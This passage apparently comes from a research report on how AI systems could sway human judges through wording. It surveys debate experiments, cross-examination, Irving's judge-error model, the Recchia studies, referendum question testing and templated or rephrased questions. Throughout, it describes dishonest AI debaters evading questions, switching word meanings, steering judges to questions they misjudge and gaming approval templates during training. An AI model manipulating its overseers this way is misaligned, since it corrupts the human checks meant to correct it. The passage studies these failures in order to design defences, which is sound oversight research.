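Debate gives the opponent much more room to contest the wording than a warning does. In 2019 a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of AI systems, and *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes what went wrong. One debater honestly defended the right answer to a question, while the other defended a worse answer and could mislead the judge, who was not an expert. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

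At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time, and the judges were Mechanical Turk workers who tended to rush. The team then switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably.

Dishonest debaters often avoided the weak part of their case by ignoring questions, pretending not to understand them, or replying with a question of their own. In one debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether a result would still hold if the ice had varying density. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" density meant and then demanded an explanation of something else. Judges struggled to track which objections had been answered.

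The dishonest debater could also control how everyone approached the problem. A common method was to break the question down wrongly and then make claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. The honest debater had to spend the debate attacking this breakdown instead of presenting a better one. This is close to strategic framing, since the honest debater may have no false sentence to point to.

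Barnes and colleagues changed the rules so that neither side could set the terms alone. Both debaters write their arguments at the same time, without seeing each other's. Each argument consists of a main claim and two to four supporting claims, which together must fit in 250 characters. Both debaters then write objections at the same time, again within 250 characters. A debater can challenge an objection or accept it, in which case it becomes part of the argument. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which one. The debate ends when nobody challenges an objection or when it reaches its maximum number of rounds.

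The judge decides the whole debate by answering a narrow question about the last round: is the claim more accurate and helpful with the objection than without it? The protocol supplies that question, so the debaters can't reverse its polarity or leave out an answer option, but they still write the claim and the objection.

### What "displacement" means

Short statements about narrow points created a new difficulty, because 250 characters are often too few to define a word precisely. One debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, so its displacement increases and the water spills over.

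An object's displacement is the amount of water it pushes aside. A floating object pushes aside its own weight in water, so losing the air barely changes the iceberg's displacement, because it barely changes the iceberg's weight. The ice does sit lower afterwards, so more of it is under water. The argument works only if "displacement" means the water pushed aside in one step and the amount of ice under water in another.

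| Meaning of "displacement" | "The displacement increases" | "So the water spills over" |
|---|---|---|
| Space taken up by the ice alone | True | Does not follow |
| Space taken up by the ice and the air inside it | False | Would follow |

The dishonest debater could say that the word meant the ice alone when the honest debater attacked the first step, and the ice and the air when the honest debater attacked the second. The honest debater could try to explain the switch to the judge, but this didn't work reliably within the character limit. Barnes and colleagues expected the problem to be much worse for concepts less familiar than volume.

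The proposed remedy is cross-examination. The honest debater puts a question of up to 200 characters to a copy of the opponent as it was when it made the claim. Here the honest debater would ask whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. The copy doesn't know which step the honest debater will attack, so it can't pick the meaning that suits the defence. If it answers "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the second step and quotes the answer. If it answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the first.

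The copy could answer at random, but the honest debater is allowed to ask fresh copies the same question about ten times and show the judge whichever answers it likes. If each copy picks either meaning with equal probability, the chance that all ten answers agree is 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or 0.2%. If each copy gives one meaning 90% of the time, all ten agree about 35% of the time, but the honest debater then knows which meaning to argue against. A copy could also refuse to choose. Barnes and colleagues hoped that the honest debater could then rephrase the question and, if that failed, show the judge the evasion.

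A second example in their write-up shows that even a debate about arithmetic can depend on wording. The dishonest debater claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7), and that two of them are "between 5 and 10". Under cross-examination, the debater has to say whether "between" includes 5. If it does, the claim about the two primes is true, but the debater has counted 5 twice to reach five. If it doesn't, that claim is false because only 7 is left.

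People can't save copies of themselves as an AI system can, so the human debaters had to approximate the rule. When an answer surprised the opponent, the debaters went back to the earlier round, fixed the answer and played on from there. The researchers also proposed, but hadn't tested, a version with two-person teams in which a partner who had seen only the earlier part of the debate would answer too. In discussion, one reader suggested asking both partners a yes-or-no question and making them lose if their answers differed. Another replied that the partners could then agree always to say "yes", and suggested randomly negating the question for one of them.

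Cross-examination makes a debater settle on one meaning, but it does much less against a wording whose meaning is already clear. A system that asks "Is this summary acceptable?" can give every questioner the same exact definition of "acceptable" and still get more passes than it would by asking whether the summary has serious faults. The opponent's best reply is to show the judge the other wording, as in Druckman's experiment.

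### What the trials left unsolved

Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several examples, but that is far from showing that judges would reach the 90% target. A mathematical argument also supports it. In an idealised debate between systems with unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the problems that a debate can settle from PSPACE, the class a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, to NEXP, a class that researchers believe is much larger. The proof replaces the human judge with a simple algorithm that isn't susceptible to framing.

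The largest remaining problem was an argument that neither debater fully understood. Elizabeth Barnes ran into it while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was sure that, without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise a perpetual motion machine would be possible. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which links a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue for the opposite answer, and she couldn't find the mistake in that argument. Under the rules, an argument counts as correct if the opponent can't find a flaw in it.

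Suppose such an argument contains eight small errors and each round narrows the debate to half of what is left. An honest debater who can't tell where the errors are has to choose a half at random. On average, one error remains after three rounds, and after ten rounds the chance that any remain is less than 1%. The judge then sees a small, true claim and accepts the whole argument. Barnes and Christiano later called this the obfuscated arguments problem. It gives a dishonest system a reason to choose wording that confuses its opponent as well as the judge.

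Training raised further doubts. Cross-examination rewards a debater for agreeing with its own copies while being unpredictable to its opponent, which may also be a copy. Barnes and colleagues thought this game might have no stable solution. They also told judges to assume that one debater was completely honest, but early in training both may be dishonest. A judge who punishes any lie equally then gives neither a reason to become slightly more honest. These concerns are still current. The title of a July 2026 research update on training models through debate reports more accurate proposals "alongside Judge Hacking".

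### Steering towards the questions that judges get wrong

A debater can exploit a judge without any ambiguity if it can choose which question the judge finally answers. Geoffrey Irving, one of debate's inventors, modelled this in May 2025 in a post for UK AISI. Let μ be a distribution of questions, meaning a list of possible questions and how often each comes up. Irving assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction of them, called ε, but that nobody knows which:

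P(judge is wrong about *x*) ≤ ε, for a question *x* drawn from μ

If ε is 1%, a judge who gets random questions from μ answers at most 1% of them wrong on average. Suppose the error rate is the full 1% and the debaters can end the debate on any of 1,000 questions drawn independently from μ. The judge will get about 10 of these questions wrong, and the chance of getting none wrong is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. A dishonest debater who knew which questions the judge would get wrong, and could always steer the debate to one where the mistake helped its case, would win every time, even though the judge is 99% accurate on random questions.

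Partial knowledge also helps the debater. Suppose it recognises 90% of the bad questions but wrongly suspects 5% of the good ones. It then suspects about 58 questions, of which 9 are bad, so picking one of these at random raises the error rate from 1% to 15%. Every alternative wording counts as another question in this model, so a larger allowed set gives the debater more chances to find a bad one. However, paraphrases of one question are far from independent, and a hundred of them may contain no bad one.

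A low error rate on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that judges will be reliable in a debate. Irving distinguishes the natural distribution, the questions that people normally get, from the induced distribution, the questions that reach the judge after the debaters have learned to play well. Trained debaters may produce questions so odd that they all fall within the worst 1% of the natural distribution. Developers can observe the induced distribution by running the debaters, but they may not know the natural one. The error rate on either distribution remains an assumption.

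Irving's proposed defence lets one side overwrite some of the judge's answers. One system, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and another, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ. Whenever the debate consults the judge on a marked question, Bob can replace the answer with any other. If both systems have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size.

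For example, suppose μ contains 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may overwrite 10 answers. Bob wins if Alice's case depends on one badly worded question, because he can overwrite the answer. But if her case depends on a majority of 21 separate checks that all support her, Bob can reverse only 10, and Alice wins by 11 to 10. Alice therefore does better by supporting a claim in many independent ways than by finding the one question that gets a favourable verdict. But Bob can also overwrite correct answers, so Alice will lose on some true statements.

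Bob can't write down a complete list of marked questions because there are too many possible questions, so Irving borrows the idea behind cross-examination. After Bob has seen the statement under debate, the protocol saves a copy of him, called Cliff. Cliff decides whether to mark each question as it comes up, and the protocol resets Cliff every time so that earlier decisions can't influence later ones. It also tests Cliff on random questions from μ to make sure that Cliff doesn't mark too many. Cliff needs a good strategy before the debate begins, which could be very hard to achieve, and Irving isn't sure how to relax that requirement.

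In the discussion of the post, the researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε. An experiment can measure judges' error rate only on questions whose right answers are known, and nobody knows the right answers to many important questions. Irving replied that developers who know μ can sometimes get more accurate answers from larger, more expert teams with more time, and compare the judges' answers with those. Failing that, they could raise ε until the protocol stops producing useful work and then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this second method "isn't amazing". It sets ε near the highest value at which the protocol is still useful, which may be lower than the judges' real error rate.

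Errors caused by wording are a partial exception to Dai's point. If a question has a right answer, anyone who would answer two equivalent wordings inconsistently must be wrong on at least one of them. In the invented example, at least 15% of reviewers would do so, so at least 7.5% of the answers across the two wordings are wrong. A developer can learn this without knowing whether the summary is good, but Irving's protocol requires an upper bound on the error rate.

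Dai also doubted that many true claims have an argument that survives Bob's changes. Dai imagined replacing the judge with an oracle that correctly answers whether any computer program will ever stop running. If the debate is about one program, Bob can overwrite every answer relevant to it, because those answers are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs. Alice could then win only by proving the result without the oracle. The medical summary would have the same problem if μ covers everything people normally ask. Questions about one trial's drop-outs are far less than 1% of those questions, so Bob could block any claim about the drop-outs. A narrower μ, such as questions about this one trial, would avoid the problem, but somebody would have to define it and estimate the error rate within it.

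### Arguments for both answers

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested a much simpler kind of opposition on real judges. It started from the idea that judges usually know which answer the AI system prefers and may defer to it. In one experiment, 192 people recruited through Prolific each answered four two-option questions. An earlier version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports this experiment in detail. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. People first guessed, then talked to an OpenAI model from 2023, and then gave a final answer. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its own answer was right for exactly three of each person's four questions.

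Before the conversation, half of the people also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. This made them less deferential. The average change would have taken a person who started out completely uncertain to about 74% confidence in the model's answer if they had read both arguments, and to about 83% if they hadn't.

The arguments had no significant effect on overall accuracy. People who read them were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't. Always accepting the model's answer would have given 75%. But when the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate than those who hadn't. Each group had only about 96 such cases, so a difference that clear must have been large, probably about 20 points. Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss of accuracy when the model was right.

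That is what one would hope for from an opponent, but the result needs to be replicated. It came from an exploratory analysis, and the abstract of the 2026 version doesn't mention it. The model also didn't always stick to its wrong answers. People reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model was initially wrong, and in 20 of those the model argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several of its replies, or both. A system trained to be consistent would give judges fewer contradictions to catch.

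The second experiment tested something closer to question framing, because the AI system wrote questions for the judge to investigate. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4. Half also saw a prioritized list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check the answer. For example, the first question on the list for a Lojban translation was about the exact meaning of one disputed word.

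These lists of questions didn't improve accuracy. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without them, and in the first of two waves of participants they did significantly worse. Yet experts had confirmed that, whenever GPT-4's answer was wrong, at least one question on the list was likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. In both groups, doing research made people more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong. GPT-4 wasn't rewarded for misleading anyone here, but a system that was could presumably write a list that looked just as thorough and put the useful question last.

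Neither experiment was a full debate, since nobody could rebut an argument or cross-examine the other side. Judges have sometimes done much better in debates with those features. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two AI systems argue about a story that the judges couldn't read, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. The debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine, so they had some evidence whose wording neither side controlled.

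### Strong and weak judges

Irving and Askell conjectured that debate helps judges who are good enough and harms those who aren't. Suppose, for example, that a debate raises 11 points, that the judge sides with the honest debater on each with probability *q*, independently of the rest, and that whoever wins the most points wins the debate. A judge with a *q* of 0.6 gets the debate right 75% of the time, while a judge with a *q* of 0.4 gets it right only 25% of the time and would have done better with a single point, at 40%. Wording matters most when *q* is near 0.5. If a dishonest debater's phrasing lowers *q* from 0.55 to 0.45, the judge's accuracy falls from 63% to 37%.

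Some evidence suggests that contesting the wording may help some judges more than others. Chong and Druckman found that repetition sways less knowledgeable people more, while knowledgeable people are more likely to compare the strength of competing frames. An opponent who offers a better frame would therefore help knowledgeable judges, but less knowledgeable ones might follow whoever repeats a phrase most often. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people who were better with numbers were slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.25. But a test of the ability to resist tempting wrong answers, which seems more relevant, didn't predict accuracy. The experiment also wasn't designed to show whether the two arguments helped some people and harmed others.

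The 2019 trials are the main evidence that a strong judge isn't enough. Smart, motivated judges with an hour to spend still didn't reliably reach the right answer, and the dishonest debater could often avoid committing to a precise claim despite careful judging. If there is a threshold for judge strength, it may depend on the rules and the subject as much as on the judge. For example, a person could be good at judging whether 7 is prime but bad at judging whether an iceberg's displacement has increased.

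## Fixed templates and questions approved in advance

An opponent protects a judge only if it is about as good at choosing words as the system it opposes. A developer can avoid this contest by writing the question beforehand and leaving blanks, or slots, for the AI system to fill. A template for the medical summaries might read:

> Here is a summary of [name of trial]: [summary]. Known limitations: [description]. Does the summary have serious faults? Yes / No / Not sure

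The developer has fixed the polarity, the answer options and the lead-in for every summary, so the system can no longer ask whether the summary is "acceptable", leave out "Not sure" or open with a reminder that the main result is correct. The system therefore gains nothing by searching for a more favorable framing.

### What the system still controls

The system still writes the text in the slots. Under "Known limitations", it could write "some patients did not complete the trial" or "a fifth of the patients dropped out". Both are true, but the vaguer one will probably worry fewer reviewers, just as one version of the reactor request got lower harm ratings than the other. To prevent this, the developer could replace the description with "Patients who dropped out: [number]" and have ordinary software fill in the number from the trial's records.

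In Anthropic's sample code for permission prompts, Claude can freely reword its description of a command, but rewording the command itself may change what it does. A developer could drop the description, but users who can't read commands would then have little basis for deciding. The sample code also treats any reply other than "y" as a refusal, so the agent can't get approval from an empty or unclear reply.

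A template also doesn't determine which questions the system asks, when, or in what order. If there are separate templates for accuracy and completeness, the system could ask only about accuracy when a summary leaves out the drop-outs. It could also ask again after a refusal. When a user refuses an action, Claude sees the reason and may then try another approach, as a helpful agent should. But if a reviewer has a 20% chance of approving each of three similar requests, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is approved is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A developer can limit both selective and repeated asking by requiring the same questions in the same order for every summary and by counting earlier refusals.

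Some templates restrict only the form of the answer. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) sets rules for how outside programs, called servers, may ask the user of an AI application for information. On a form, the server can request only simple answers, such as text, a number, a yes or no, or choices from a list. The application must show which server is asking and offer a clear way to decline. But the server writes the message and the option labels, sets the range for numbers, and can supply a default answer that the application fills in beforehand. The restrictions are meant to keep the forms simple. An AI system that asked questions in this format could still make most of the design choices that shifted answers in surveys.

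### How the UK tests referendum questions

UK governments often want a particular result from a referendum, and they usually draft the question. The Electoral Commission, an independent body, then assesses the wording. Its *Referendum on law-making powers of the National Assembly for Wales* (2010) explains how it does this. Under its guidelines, a question should be easy to understand, to the point and unambiguous, and should not mislead voters or encourage them to favour one answer.

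The Welsh assessment took about ten weeks. Researchers asked members of the public to answer the draft question as if voting, mark any difficult words and explain what they thought the question meant. The Commission also consulted political parties, likely campaigners and plain-language experts. The interviews revealed problems the drafters had missed. For example, some people read "devolved areas" (the subjects on which the Welsh Assembly had some power to make laws) as "deprived areas".

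Some people also felt that "Do you agree…" really meant "Do you agree with me…", which made it harder to say no. The Commission thought "Should…" was the most neutral opening, but in Welsh it would have needed answers that didn't match the campaigns' likely "yes" and "no" slogans. It therefore suggested "Do you want…". It admitted that it hadn't been able to test some of its new phrases on voters.

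The same opening caused a dispute in Scotland. The Scottish government, which supported independence, proposed the question "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" Ipsos' *Referendum on Scottish Independence* describes how it tested the question for the Commission in late 2012, with 203 people in individual interviews and 62 in focus groups. Participants found the question easy to understand, but many on both sides thought it was biased towards "yes". They expected the bias to affect only people who were very undecided or easily led. Ipsos recommended "Should Scotland be an independent country?", which was the question used in the 2014 referendum.

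Before the 2016 vote on membership of the European Union, the UK government proposed the question "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with the answers "yes" and "no". The Electoral Commission (2015) tested it in five focus groups, 24 long interviews and 65 shorter ones. People understood the question, but some complained that it mentioned only one outcome and made "yes" the answer for the status quo. The Commission considered it "not significantly leading" but worried that people who wanted to leave might not accept the result. It recommended adding "or leave the European Union" and replacing "yes" and "no" with the two outcomes, and the government agreed.

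Interviews like these show whether people think a question is biased, but not how many votes the wording would shift. Polls give some idea of that. Lord Ashcroft Polls' *Electoral Commission rejects SNP’s biased referendum question* (2013) reports a survey by a Conservative peer who thought the Scottish proposal was unfair. Support for independence was 41% with the proposed question, 39% when the question said "agree or disagree", and 33% when it asked people to choose between independence and remaining in the United Kingdom. Number Cruncher Politics' *UK EU referendum* compares two split-ballot polls about EU membership. The table shows how the "yes" side's lead changed when the question named both outcomes.

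| Poll | "Yes" side | Lead with yes/no wording | Lead with both outcomes named | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lord Ashcroft, Scotland, 2012 | Independence | −18 | −34 | −16 |
| ICM, EU, May 2015 | Staying in | +18 | +10 | −8 |
| ComRes, EU, June 2015 | Staying in | +27 | +18 | −9 |

The EU polls had large margins of error, but their results were close. Leave won the 2016 referendum by just under 4 points, less than half the change in either poll. That doesn't prove the new wording decided the vote, because voters heard months of campaigning before they saw the ballot paper.

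People's impressions of bias don't match these figures very well. The Scottish interviewees objected to "Do you agree", but there is only weak evidence that removing it changes many answers. Ford, Johns and Garry's 2021 study, *Would the Scots vote for independence?*, randomly gave each of 2,837 people the original "Do you agree" proposal, the 2014 question, or one about whether Scotland should "remain" in or "leave" the United Kingdom. Support for independence was above 50% with "Do you agree", below the 2014 result of 45% with "remain" or "leave", and in between with the 2014 question. Only the difference between the highest and lowest figures was statistically significant, and only just. Meanwhile, the EU question that the Commission considered barely leading gave its "yes" side a lead 8 or 9 points larger than the alternative did. A developer who approves templates by reading them, or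 by asking reviewers whether they seem fair, could therefore miss a large effect. A split-ballot test on actual verdicts would be more likely to catch it.

The Commission can't suggest changes to the substance of a question, and it doesn't decide whether or when to hold a referendum. If developers controlled only the wording of questions, an AI system would similarly be free to decide what to ask and whether or when to ask it.

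### Why lawyers may lead some witnesses

Rule 611(c) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* generally bars lawyers in US federal courts from asking leading questions on direct examination, when they question a witness their own side has called. It ordinarily allows leading questions on cross-examination, when the other side's lawyer questions that witness.

A leading question suggests its own answer, and it can be hard to recognise from its grammar. *§ 20.03 Leading Questions*, from a treatise on evidence, gives the example of a lawyer who asks a witness to state "whether or not" the defendant was the robber, and then describes the robber's clothes, hair, beard, limp and accent. The question formally allows either answer, but the lawyer has supplied the testimony. "Do you go to law school?" also calls for a yes or no, but it isn't leading.

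According to the treatise, the rules differ because witnesses are thought to be more open to suggestion from the side that called them and to have more reason to resist it on cross-examination. The drafting committee adds in its notes, reproduced in Justia's *Rule 611* (2010), that courts can withdraw the exemption when the cross-examination is "in form only and not in fact". For example, if a patient sues a doctor and calls the doctor as a witness, the doctor's own lawyer then cross-examines a friendly client and shouldn't lead. A committee comment in Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Court Rules* takes the same view of witnesses who clearly sympathise with the lawyer questioning them.

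Someone who works with an AI assistant all day is much like the friendly witness, because they expect its questions to help them. By this reasoning, the assistant shouldn't ask its judge leading questions. A debater can safely ask them when it cross-examines a copy of its opponent, because the copy is trying to win and will resist. Leading questions are even useful there, for example to make the copy specify whether "displacement" includes the air inside the iceberg.

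The courtroom rule on leading questions depends heavily on having someone to object. The opposing lawyer can object before the witness answers, and the trial judge can rule at once. According to the committee's notes, appeal courts almost never overturn a result because of a leading question. When an agent asks its user for permission, there is usually nobody to object. A fixed template doesn't need an objector, because the developer has removed the leading question in advance.

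### When fixed words aren't clear enough

In standardised survey interviews, interviewers must read every question exactly as written. If a respondent is confused, the interviewer may repeat the question or offer a neutral prompt, but may not explain the question. This stops interviewers from steering answers, but it can leave respondents answering a different question from the one the researchers had in mind.

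*Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000) gives the example of a babysitter who works for several families and is asked "did you have more than one job?" The official definition counts this work as one job, but a strictly standardised interviewer can't say so. Rewriting the question would help babysitters, but other people will have different complications. Conrad and Schober argue that no single wording can make clear to everyone how the question applies to them.

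In an earlier laboratory experiment, they asked people survey questions about fictional characters, to be able to check the answers. Almost everyone answered correctly in simple cases, but in complicated ones, answers were almost 60% more accurate when interviewers could explain the question in their own words. Those interviews took more than three times as long.

In the 2000 study, interviewers telephoned 227 people twice, about a week apart, and asked the same questions about their homes and purchases. The first interview was always strict. In the second, interviewers could explain the questions to about half the people. *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions* (Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun, 2020) summarises the results. People changed 22% of their answers when the second interviewer could explain, compared with 11% when both interviews were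 strict. When people said they had bought something, the purchases they listed fitted the official definition 95% of the time with explanations and 57% without.

Reviewers of the medical summary could have the same difficulty with "serious faults" if nobody tells them whether omissions count. If the AI system explained the term, it could define a fault as a false statement and get the summary passed, so the developer should write the definition instead. Some survey organisations let interviewers read out a scripted definition on request, but Hubbard and colleagues note that people rarely ask for clarification, even when encouraged to. It would be safer to show the definition to every reviewer, though some won't read it.

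Two findings that seem to support giving the interviewer more freedom don't carry over easily to an AI system with a stake in the answer. In a study of 490 people, Hubbard and colleagues found that explanations helped about as much with opinion questions as with factual ones. However, they judged this by how often people changed their answers, and a manipulative interviewer would also cause changes. West, Conrad and colleagues found that explanations didn't substantially increase the similarity between answers given to the same interviewer (*Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*, 2018). That is reassuring when interviewers have different habits, but if they were all copies of one AI system and pushed the same way, this measure would show no difference between them.

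*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) draws on the same research and describes how conversation also lets interviewers check with people that they have understood an answer. An AI system that did this with a reviewer would need a template for the check as well, because a question like "So you found no serious faults?" is also leading.

### A fixed bias and a chosen one

A fixed template gives every question the same frame, but that frame may not be neutral. In 2013 the Electoral Commission tested several yes/no questions about EU membership that made clear the UK was already a member. LSE's *The Electoral Commission's advice to Parliament about the wording of any referendum* reports that some people saw a bias in every one. The Commission later rejected the yes/no format for the EU membership vote. Yet the Council of Europe's *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums*, which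 also calls for unbiased questions, allows only yes, no or blank votes.

A fault in a template also recurs each time someone uses it. England has standard questions for local votes on neighbourhood plans, so areas don't have to draft their own. Out-Law's *DCLG must amend Neighbourhood Plan referendum questions, says Electoral Commission* reports that the Electoral Commission found the government's original drafts "difficult for voters to understand". Without that check, each area would have voted on a confusing question.

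The best defence of templates is that developers can measure a fixed bias and correct for it. Suppose that 70% of reviewers pass summaries under a template that asks whether each summary is acceptable. When similar reviewers examine the same summaries with a full checklist and plenty of time, only 55% pass them. In the earlier model, where each wording adds a push to reviewers' scores, the template's push is about 0.4. The developer can use this figure to estimate that a summary that 60% of reviewers pass under the template would get about 44% after a careful review, and one that 95% pass would get about 89%. The developer still has to decide that the careful review is the right standard, but everyone can see and dispute that decision.

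This correction fails if the system chooses the question. It could use the favourable wording for weak summaries and a less favourable one for summaries that would pass anyway, so the bias would be larger for the weak summaries. If the developer applied the same average correction to all of them, the weak summaries would still look too good and the strong ones would look worse than they are.

Even with a fixed question, the correction doesn't work for a single person's approval of an agent's command, because it adjusts the share of reviewers who say yes. In that case, the developer could use what they know about the bias to decide which commands need a second person's approval.

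The bias can also vary with the topic inserted into the template. A developer who measured the gap between "not allow" and "forbid" on interracial marriage in 1989, and used it to correct answers about a communist's speech, would have been off by 12 points.

The change to "remain" and "leave" can even have opposite effects on different subjects. It helped the side that wanted to leave the EU in the EU polls, but hurt the side that wanted to leave the UK in the Scottish experiment. The loss of "yes" could explain both results, because "yes" had been the answer for staying in the EU and for Scottish independence. Ford and colleagues suggest that the words themselves also mattered in Scotland after 2016, because many supporters of independence had wanted to remain in the EU and may have disliked choosing an option called "leave". A bias measured on one subject may therefore be a poor guide to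 the bias on another, or on the same subject a few years later.

If a template's bias depends on what fills its slot, training can exploit the bias without changing the template. For example, reviewers who look for serious faults may find more of them in a long summary because it contains more claims. Training would then favour shorter summaries, even if they left out more of the important information. A correction that was accurate at the start would become less accurate as the system adapted, so the developer would have to repeat the careful review during training.

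### Questions that nobody foresaw

Templates work best for recurring questions, such as whether a summary is good or whether a command may run, and work badly when an agent runs into something unexpected. Suppose the agent finds that two of the trial's tables give different numbers of patients. If it can use only approved questions, it may have no way to ask which table is right. It would then have to guess or stop, because waiting ten weeks for someone to test a new question would be impractical.

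One compromise is to require templates for verdicts used to train, score or authorise the system, and to let it word other questions freely. This would keep most of the benefit of clarifying questions. But the answer to a harmless-looking question can also give the system an easier job, as in the earlier example of short and detailed summaries. The developer would have to check that the system doesn't gain more from one answer than from another.

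### Choosing from an approved list

Another compromise is to approve several templates and let the system choose the one that fits best. In 2013 the Commission similarly offered Parliament two wordings of the EU question, one with "yes" and "no" and the other with "remain" and "leave". The government put the yes/no version in its 2015 bill. It may have done so innocently, because the Commission hadn't fully tested the other version. Even so, judging by the polls, the choice between the two approved questions made a difference of 8 or 9 points to the lead.

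Measuring the bias of each template on the list would solve only part of the problem. Suppose the push of template *t* on summary *i* is

*b*ₜ + *c*ₜᵢ

where *b*ₜ is the template's average push and *c*ₜᵢ is the extra push it gives this particular summary. The developer can measure *b*ₜ and subtract it. The system can still choose the template with the highest *c*ₜᵢ for each summary. If these extra pushes are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of *σ*, the expected gain from choosing among *k* templates is *σ* × *m*(*k*), where *m*(*k*) is the expected maximum used earlier.

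The table shows the result on an evenly split question. As before, the pushes have an overall standard deviation of 0.2. The extra pushes account for a quarter of the variance, so *σ* is 0.1.

| Approved templates | Pass rate with no correction | Pass rate after correcting for each template's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 54% | 52% |
| 5 | 59% | 55% |
| 10 | 62% | 56% |

Correcting for the averages halves the push the system gains, but the system keeps some advantage even when the list is short. The figures are for a system that can predict exactly how each template will affect each summary. In practice it would gain less, though training on many verdicts could improve its predictions.

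The developer can avoid this by approving only one wording for each subject. The list could then include one question about accuracy and one about completeness. The system would still gain if it could choose the subject, because a summary that omits the drop-outs may deserve to pass on accuracy and fail on completeness. Requiring judges to answer both questions about every medical summary would prevent that.

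The system could also propose new templates for the developer to approve. This would make the list more useful over time, but approval is another human judgment that the system can learn to influence. If developers approve any template that seems fair, training will favour wordings that look neutral but still produce more passes. So developers would need to run a split-ballot test on each proposal, using summaries that the system didn't pick.

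## Neutral rephrasers and asking the same question several ways

Templates don't cover questions that nobody foresaw. For those, a developer could let the AI system choose what to ask but have a neutral rephraser, a separate person or model, rewrite each question before the judge sees it.

Suppose the system submits the question "This summary reports the main result correctly, so is it acceptable?" The rephraser is given this question and the summary, but not which answer would earn the system a reward. It writes "Is this summary acceptable or not acceptable?" A checker compares the two questions and sends the new one back if the meaning has changed. The judge sees only the version that passes the check.

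The desired verdict can't always be hidden from the rephraser. When an agent asks to run a command, for example, "yes" is obviously the desired answer. Even then, it helps that the rephraser's reward doesn't depend on the judge's answer.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a paper about training language models, includes a working instruction for this kind of rewriting, although another language model reads the results instead of a person. The rephraser must remove flattery, leading language and stated opinions, but keep the facts that the task needs. It must never reverse an opinion, because that would slant the question the other way.

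An imperfect rephraser can still be useful. In the earlier model of choosing among wordings, the best of *k* wordings pushes every judge's score up by *s* × *m*(*k*) on average. If a share *c* of each wording's push survives the rewrite, the average push becomes *c* × *s* × *m*(*k*). With *s* at 0.2 and 100 wordings, the system gets 69% approval on an evenly split question without a rephraser. It gets 60% if half of the push survives, 55% if a quarter does, and 50% if none does.

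### What goes wrong in a rewrite

A rephraser that removes loaded words may keep the system's choice of facts. The clause about the main result is true and relevant, so a cautious rephraser might leave it in. But the same rephraser might delete a relevant fact from an honest question. Cutting the middle clause from "Is this summary, which omits the drop-outs, acceptable?" makes the question more neutral, and the judge then isn't told about the drop-outs. To know which facts matter, the rephraser would have to read the trial. It would then do part of the judge's work, and its opinion of the summary could influence the question.

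Rewriting can also change what a question means. In *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires*, Adhikari, Weber and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write statements about trust in the US government, try them out on 50 imaginary respondents and revise those that caused difficulty. It revised ten, including one in which "I feel confident" became "I hold a cautious optimism". It also changed a statement that the government's policies were effectively addressing the nation's key problems to one that only "some" policies effectively address economic, healthcare and educational challenges. Someone who thinks that most policies fail could reject the old statement and accept the new one.

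Thirteen survey experts found GPT-4o's revised statements less clear than the originals (2.95 against 3.61 on a five-point scale) and more biased (3.13 against 2.83). A group of 238 people recruited online also found them less clear but noticed no difference in bias. GPT-4o revised the statements to make them more precise, so the experiment doesn't show how it would have done if told to preserve their meaning. In a second experiment, it adapted five American questions about climate change for South Africans. There, 118 people found the new versions slightly clearer and less biased, though those differences could be due to chance.

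The checker is supposed to catch changes like "some". *Framing Matters* (2026) used a language model to check that reworded decision problems kept the content that matters for the decision, and people gave the reworded versions high ratings. But they apparently rated only versions that had already passed the check, so their ratings are little evidence of how many sound versions it rejected. A stricter check would apply the original and reworded questions to test cases, such as a summary with a false statement, one with an omission and one that is only clumsy. If a consistent reader would have to answer the two questions differently in any of these cases, the rewrite has changed the meaning.

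The hardest failure to prevent is that the system learns to write for the rephraser. Suppose that the rewritten question has a push of

*c* × *b* + *d* + *e*

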